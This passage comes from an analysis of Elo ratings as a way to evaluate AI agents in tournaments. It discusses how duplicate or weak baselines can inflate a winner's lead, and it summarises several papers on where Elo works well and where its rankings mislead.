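The touchdown tournament included each baseline with and without a safety filter. In the symmetric game, the filter changed the baselines' win rates modestly, so the two versions of each may act partly as copies, although similar average win rates can hide different results against particular opponents. In the asymmetric game, the filter lowered some win rates so much that the two versions were clearly not copies.

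S2C, the winning method, had only one entry. Of the tournament's 36 pairings, 28 were between baselines. These results affected S2C's lead over the runner-up, but it's not obvious whether they raised or lowered it. Researchers could check by fitting the ratings once with only the unfiltered baselines and once with only the filtered ones. They could also keep all nine entries and give each version of a baseline half the usual weight. If S2C's lead hardly changed, duplicate entries wouldn't be a concern.

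Weak baselines can inflate a winner's Elo lead, even over a strong rival. Suppose the winner beats its rival in 55% of games and a weak baseline in 95%, while the rival beats the weak baseline in 70%. The table shows the effect of adding three copies of the weak baseline to the tournament.

| Pool | Winner's average win rate | Rival's average win rate | Winner's Elo lead over rival | Predicted score against rival |
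|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak baseline | 75% | 57.5% | 97 | 0.64 |
| Four weak baselines | 87% | 65% | 191 | 0.75 |

Adding the extra baselines almost doubles the winner's Elo lead over its rival, although the winner still wins only 55% of their games. If win rates depended only on the difference between two agents' ratings, as Elo assumes, the extra baselines would raise both agents' average win rates but leave the Elo lead unchanged.

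Half of S2C's eight opponents in the symmetric touchdown game were versions of the two weakest baselines, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Whether this inflated S2C's lead depends on the individual match-ups, so its direct results against its strongest rivals are worth checking as well as its rating.

### When Elo ratings work well

Elo ratings take little compute, are easy to read, and are simpler than any of the alternatives. They can also predict the result of a match between two agents that have never met, as long as results against other opponents connect them. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) gives simplicity, familiarity and ease of interpretation as Elo's main advantages, although it also uses another method that can detect cycles.

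Elo ratings also have the advantage of combining many noisy results. In simulations for *RoboPhD* (2026), a system that improves AI agents through repeated competitions, three agents of slightly different ability competed on ten problems at a time. The best agent won only 26.7% of single rounds, less than the one in three expected by chance, partly because of how the competition handled close results. With Elo ratings carried over from round to round, it came first 43.7% of the time. Any sensible running average should bring a similar benefit, so this result supports combining results in general rather than Elo in particular.

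Ratings can also be stable within a given pool. *CodeClash* (2025), a set of programming contests for language models, reports that more than 98% of pairs of models kept the same order across repeated resampling of the results. Resampling shows how much the ranking depends on chance, but it uses the same opponents each time, so it can't show how the ranking would change with a different pool.

Elo ratings work best when future opponents resemble those in the pool. Because the fit reproduces each agent's total score, an agent that meets the same mix of opponents again should average about the score its rating predicts, even if the predictions for individual opponents are wrong. In the first example, A's predicted scores of 0.67 against B and 0.78 against C add up to 1.45, as do its actual scores of 0.55 and 0.90. But if A later plays only B, it will win 55% of its games instead of the predicted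 67%.

A fixed pool of opponents makes ratings comparable over time but can encourage agents to specialise in beating that pool. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rates game-playing agents against frozen opponents whose ratings never change, so new entries can't shift the scale. But the agents received feedback from matches against these same opponents while they were improving. The paper therefore cautions that its ratings don't measure how well the agents would do against opponents they haven't seen.
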